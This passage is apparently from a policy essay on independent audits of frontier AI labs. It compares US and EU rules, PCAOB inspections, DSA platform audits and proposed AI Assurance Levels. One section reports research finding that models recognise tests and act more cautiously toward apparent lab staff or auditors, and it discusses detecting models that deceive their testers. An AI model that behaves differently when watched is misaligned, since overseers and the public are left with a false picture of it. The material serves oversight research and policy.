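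A new California bill would go much further and place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). In Congress, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also require independent audits. Given SB 53's history, either requirement could be dropped before the final vote.

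### The European Commission's right to look inside

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a yearly outside audit of the most advanced models either. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their own models using state-of-the-art methods and reduce any systemic risks they find. The voluntary code of practice provides for outside evaluators.

A company that signs the code agrees to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test its models, with two main exceptions. It can skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is realistic, given how few qualified evaluators there are, but it could also let a company avoid independent testing by advertising terms that no good evaluator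 would accept. The company chooses the evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code.

The Commission's own powers are much stronger. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on these models, including by demanding documents under Article 91. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether a company complies, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

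The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American evaluator has a comparable power. When Anthropic declined a request from METR, METR could only accept the refusal. Experts whom the Commission appoints also don't depend on the developer to invite them back.

But the Commission doesn't have to use this power to investigate on any fixed schedule, so a developer might go years without an evaluation if nothing looks wrong from outside. The Wirecard and McKesson accounts also looked fine from outside, and routine audits exist partly to check companies that nobody suspects yet. The public also won't necessarily see the Commission's findings in any detail.

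### What happened when platforms had to hire auditors

The EU already requires audits in another part of the technology industry. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year.

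The act is far more specific than the White House accord about who can perform an audit. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

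The act requires platforms to give auditors "access to all relevant data and premises", answer their questions and refrain from undermining the audit. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report. Unless the result is fully positive, it must also explain within a month what it will do about the recommendations or why it won't follow them.

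The standard is the weakest part. Some duties are easy to check, such as whether a platform has a public archive of its advertisements. Others use words like "timely" or require measures against social risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the EU set no numerical benchmark for most of these. Accounting firms raised the problem when the Commission consulted on the audit rules in 2023. In practice, platforms supplied many of the definitions and benchmarks.

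For example, suppose one platform defines a timely answer to a complaint as one within 24 hours, and another as one within a week. An auditor samples 200 complaints at each and finds that 98% met the platform's own limit. Both platforms get a positive conclusion, though users of the second may wait seven times as long. The auditor could object that a week is too slow, but would have no official limit to cite.

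The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Many of the large platforms received a negative overall opinion, because a negative conclusion on any one duty is enough to cause it. These platforms often passed on most of the individual duties. Auditors hired by the companies still put specific failures on the public record, and the companies had to respond. No AI developer has yet had to respond to failures that its own auditor made public.

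The auditors also said what they couldn't judge, as the act requires. Some declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same platform. This was cautious, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left readers without an opinion on some of the matters most open to doubt. On the broadest duties, such as assessing a platform's risks to elections or children, auditors could more easily check that the platform had followed a sensible process than that it had reached the right answer.

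An AI audit law modelled on the DSA would give auditors much better access than they have now and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. Benchmarks would probably be a bigger problem than they are under the DSA, because an AI safety failure is harder to recognise than a late reply to a complaint. The table compares the instruments, with the DSA in the last row.

| Instrument | Independence | Record access | External standard | Outside audit and penalties |
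|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised but undefined | Not mentioned | None: controls must work "as intended" | Auditor due by 31 December 2026; no penalty |
| Federal pre-release framework | Free of developers' money, but open to political pressure | Up to 30 days with the model, if the developer agrees | Written by government, but secret | Government testing with no public report; voluntary |
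| Illinois SB 315 | Required by law | Untested until 2028 | Probably weak, since it follows California's approach | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No rule, because it requires no auditor | Mostly reports and summaries from the company | The company's own framework, with legal force | No audit; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No rule, because it requires no auditor | Mostly reports from the company | The company's own framework | No audit; up to $1 million for a first violation |
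| EU AI Act | Strong when the Commission or its experts evaluate | Strong: can include source code | Partial: the law sets duties, and companies set their risk limits | No yearly audit; up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| EU code of practice | Required, but the company chooses the evaluator | "Appropriate" access | Partial, for the same reason | Outside evaluation with exceptions; voluntary to sign |
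| EU Digital Services Act | Detailed rules, but the platform chooses and pays | Strong: data, premises and answers to questions | Partial: the law sets duties, and platforms supply many benchmarks | Yearly audit and public report; up to 6% of revenue |

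## Where the requirements conflict and what they leave out

No law or promise yet gives an AI auditor independence, full access and an outside standard together. This is partly because of politics and partly because the requirements conflict with one another. Even an audit that met all three could fail because the auditors lacked skill, nobody checked their work, or nobody could act on their report.

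### Deep access and the developer's goodwill

The more an evaluator can see, the more it loses if the developer withdraws consent. Close contact, which helps auditors understand a company, can also make them sympathetic to it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who are "almost your friends". Yet he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

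Financial auditing eased this conflict through law. Auditors in the UK have a legal right to see a company's books, so their access doesn't depend on managers' goodwill. The law also makes it harder to dismiss an auditor. A listed company in the US must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company disclosed. In the UK, removing an auditor early requires a shareholder vote. Professional bodies made access less risky for companies, since an accountant who leaks a client's secrets can lose their licence.

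These requirements don't prevent friendships between auditors and the people they audit, which is one reason US law makes the lead audit partner step aside after five years. AI evaluators could rotate too, but so few people can do the work that a strict limit might leave nobody to take over. A legal right of access is more practical. Until one exists, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without good reason, which would at least discourage refusals.

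### Outside standards and inside knowledge

Someone who has never worked on a system may not know what a good standard for it would contain. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that in every project she helps the client define what "good" means. One client worried that an AI navigation system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that risk, so her company invented a test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which describes her work, acknowledges that criteria made this way fit the product but don't allow comparisons between firms. The client also helps write the standard for its own product.

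The problem is worse for the most advanced models. Developers keep secret, for example, how much they gain from better algorithms. A standards body that relied on public information would have to set a threshold for those gains without knowing how large they are.

Accounting dealt with this by letting insiders advise without giving them the final decision. In 1984 FASB, the body that sets US accounting standards, created a task force of accountants and company executives to suggest how companies should account for new kinds of transactions. Its conclusions take effect only if FASB ratifies them. Audit firms also examine many companies, so knowledge of a new practice spreads beyond the company that invented it.

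Developers' staff could advise an AI standards body on the same terms. Evaluators who have worked inside several developers would be even more useful, because they can compare them. But confidentiality agreements limit what these evaluators can share, and they need the developers' consent to learn more. A legal right of access would therefore help with standards as well as audits, particularly if it let auditors brief the standards body in private.

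### Competence and liability

An independent auditor with full access still needs the expertise to recognise problems. Chiodo thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members can do. This is stricter than accounting, where an auditor who can't value an oil field hires a geologist and stays responsible for the audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a lead auditor brings in specialist subcontractors.

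Finding good specialists is difficult, though. According to Fathom, some people in the field understand evidence and independence and others understand how AI systems fail, but few understand both. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, feels sorry for clients because they can read an evaluator's impressive LinkedIn profile but can't tell whether that person has ever done an evaluation. Exams and licences partly solve this problem for accountants. A licensing exam for AI evaluators could cover statistics or computer security, but it would be much harder to test whether someone can detect a model deceiving its testers, since researchers are still working out how to do that.

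Nobody has settled who is liable if an AI system passes an independent evaluation and then causes harm. Investors can sue a careless financial auditor, which gives auditors a reason to check more carefully. The same threat of lawsuits could drive away the small nonprofits that do much of today's AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A fee that size would not justify accepting liability for a billion-dollar accident.

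A reasonable compromise would make evaluators liable for careless work, but not for every harm that follows a careful opinion. Brown also wants insurance designed for the profession. But courts and insurers would need to know what counts as careful work. Without accepted methods, a judge would struggle to decide whether an evaluator that missed a dangerous ability was negligent or unlucky.

### Inspecting the auditors

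Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB has inspected the firms that audit American listed companies. It visits firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, and by law it must publish the results. The most common measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the inspectors think the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence.

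A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not the company's own books. In one deficient audit, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue.

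The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports a rate of 5% at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The rate was much higher at two smaller firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). For 2024, the PCAOB put the rate across all inspected firms at 39%.

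These rates don't estimate the quality of all of a firm's work, because inspectors pick most audits for their risk and then examine only parts of them. Inspectors found three of 64 Deloitte audits deficient, and had chosen all three for risk. They had picked only 12 of the 64 at random, and found none of those deficient. If one in ten of all Deloitte's audits had been deficient, a random sample of 12 would still have had a 28% chance of including no deficient audits (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28).

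The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, treats the decline as meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats it with more suspicion. Continuing the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and the post puts the odds that the latest fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000.

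Before the results came out, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings privately. The four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that the new board may have removed some of its staff's findings, but labels this speculation.

The 1 in 14,000 figure is less damning than it sounds, because it is valid only if the two years' audits were comparable, and the PCAOB warns that it selects audits differently from year to year. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton also show that inspectors were still finding problems, although a regulator that was lenient only with the most powerful firms would produce the same pattern. Outsiders can't settle the question because the process is confidential by law.

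Even so, investors seem to value inspections. They responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after public oversight of auditors began, which suggests they found the figures more credible.

AI evaluators have no such inspector. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. It would need some protection from political pressure, and ideally access to developers' records, because an inspector who saw only the evaluator's files would struggle to notice that the developer had withheld evidence from the evaluator.

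### Someone who can act on the report

Firms won't take inspectors seriously without penalties. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

Someone also has to be able to act against the audited company. According to Duflo and colleagues, almost 10% of plants in Gujarat had their water or electricity cut off for a time in the year before the trial because of pollution violations. An accurate reading could therefore have serious consequences. A listed company that can't get a clean audit opinion may have trouble raising money or staying on the stock exchange.

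AI evaluators have much less enforcement to back up their findings. When METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support one of its claims, METR could publish its criticism but couldn't make Anthropic correct the report or delay a model. Publicity puts some pressure on a company that wants to look responsible, but may have little effect on one that doesn't care.

### What auditors promise and what the public hears

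Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what auditors say it does. A clean opinion means the auditor has concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the accounts give a fair picture, but many people take it as a guarantee that the company is honest and financially healthy. Explaining audits better can help when the public expects the impossible, such as auditors detecting every fraud. It doesn't excuse auditors who skip something they could easily have done, as McKesson's auditors did when they didn't write to its customers.

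For AI, the gap may already be wide. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly and proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify the slowdown. If the evaluators reported nothing unusual, many people would conclude that the companies had slowed down. But to confirm that, the evaluators would have to rule out undisclosed training runs, which is far harder than checking disclosed ones.

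The word "audit" adds to the confusion. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that it is almost impossible to know what people mean by "AI audit", because the term can refer to a check of a company's governance or a test for bias, which are very different jobs.

### Michael Power's critique

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thinks audits can reassure people without giving them any more control. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) examines the spread of auditing through British public life. His argument goes roughly like this:

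1. Auditors can't easily observe whether a school or hospital does good work, so they check its systems for managing quality.
2. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want, which may have little to do with its real work.
3. A clean report comforts the public, who then ask fewer questions.
4. When a scandal exposes a failure, the usual response is more auditing, because nobody has a good measure of whether audits work.

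PwC's assessments of Facebook fit this description well. The White House accord could fit it too, if companies hired auditors by the deadline and officials took the signed contracts as a sign that the models were under control.

Power wrote in The Independent that businesses and public bodies need strict and often very demanding outside checks to prevent fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. In *The audit society* (Power, 2000), an essay of second thoughts, he conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses critics who think he focused too much on the UK and on cases that already fitted his theory.

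The Gujarat trial is probably the best reply to him. The old audits gave the kind of comfort he describes, while the redesigned ones led to more truthful reports and less pollution. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015. Audits can therefore produce real control, at least when someone checks the auditors' readings and a regulator can punish the violations they find.

But Power's argument is stronger where nobody can repeat the auditor's measurement, as with most claims that a model won't escape human control. It is also a good reason to keep protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers after audits become compulsory.

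### When the model reacts to the auditor

Unlike a bank balance, a model's behaviour might change because an auditor is examining it. Some models recognise tests, and they may also respond to who seems to be running the test. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported giving models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but with users who appeared to work at AI labs, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically.

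Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person using them. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, this is not visible in newer models. An auditor who gives their real name may therefore see a more careful model than the public does, and might not be able to tell.

Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt isn't convinced, because a random sample of ordinary conversations can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Auditors will probably need both methods. They could, for example, disguise some tests as ordinary requests and compare the results with those of openly labelled tests. A large difference would be worth reporting even if the model passed both.

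Audits of models also go out of date faster than financial audits. A company's accounts for 2025 describe a year that is over, so a sound opinion on them stays sound. But developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose an audit starts on the day a model is released and takes three months, and the developer replaces the model four months after release. The report would describe the current model for only one month.

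They suggest checking each part of a company at a rate that matches how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically. They would state which model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse after a material change. However, the field hasn't agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. Audits of governance stay valid for longer, but Power's criticism applies most strongly to them.

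### The four AI Assurance Levels

In their January 2026 report, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3, which cover only an evaluator's access.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system through an API, a few internal documents and the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor found no glaring problems, but relied heavily on the company's word |
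| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records and interviews across departments | Months at least | The conclusion rests mainly on direct evidence. The audit can catch negligence and cherry-picked tests, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models and their internals, training data, and any process or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely to be true. The audit can catch most concealment, including major secret training runs |
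| AAL-4 (very high) | Full access to systems, hardware and staff, with inspections at short notice | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if a company with great resources tries to cheat |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year.

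In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. METR's work since then has been both below and above that level. Its October review of Anthropic's risk report would rank below AAL-1, because METR relied on the report alone. Its eleven weeks inside the company came close to AAL-2 in some ways, with interviews and internal data on computing power. But AAL-2 includes repeating a sample of internal tests, and METR couldn't repeat the tests of unreleased models because it didn't try those models itself. The embedded team that started in October could reach AAL-2 if it gets access to both internal information and the unreleased models.

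Verifying the slowdown that Amodei proposed would take at least AAL-3, because audits at the lower levels can't detect secret training runs. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

AAL-4 would need technology that isn't ready either. Computers would have to keep logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, and chips would have to produce proof of what they had run. Auditors would destroy a few chips to look for tampering. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying an arms control treaty, and suggest it might one day support a US-China agreement on AI safety.

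AAL-1 resembles limited assurance, the lighter of accounting's two levels. Reasonable assurance, the other level, is harder to match to a single AAL. It requires a financial auditor to look for material errors caused by fraud as well as by mistakes, whereas AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so AAL-3 is closer on that point. AAL-4 goes beyond anything in ordinary accounting, where auditors accept that a clever enough conspiracy may fool them.

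The two scales also measure slightly different things. An accountant can give limited or reasonable assurance on the same claim, and must be independent either way. Higher AALs also widen what the auditor examines, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3, and the independence rules are looser at the low end. Two developers could both advertise an AAL-2 audit when one covered a single product and the other most of what the company runs, so readers would need to know the scope as well as the level.
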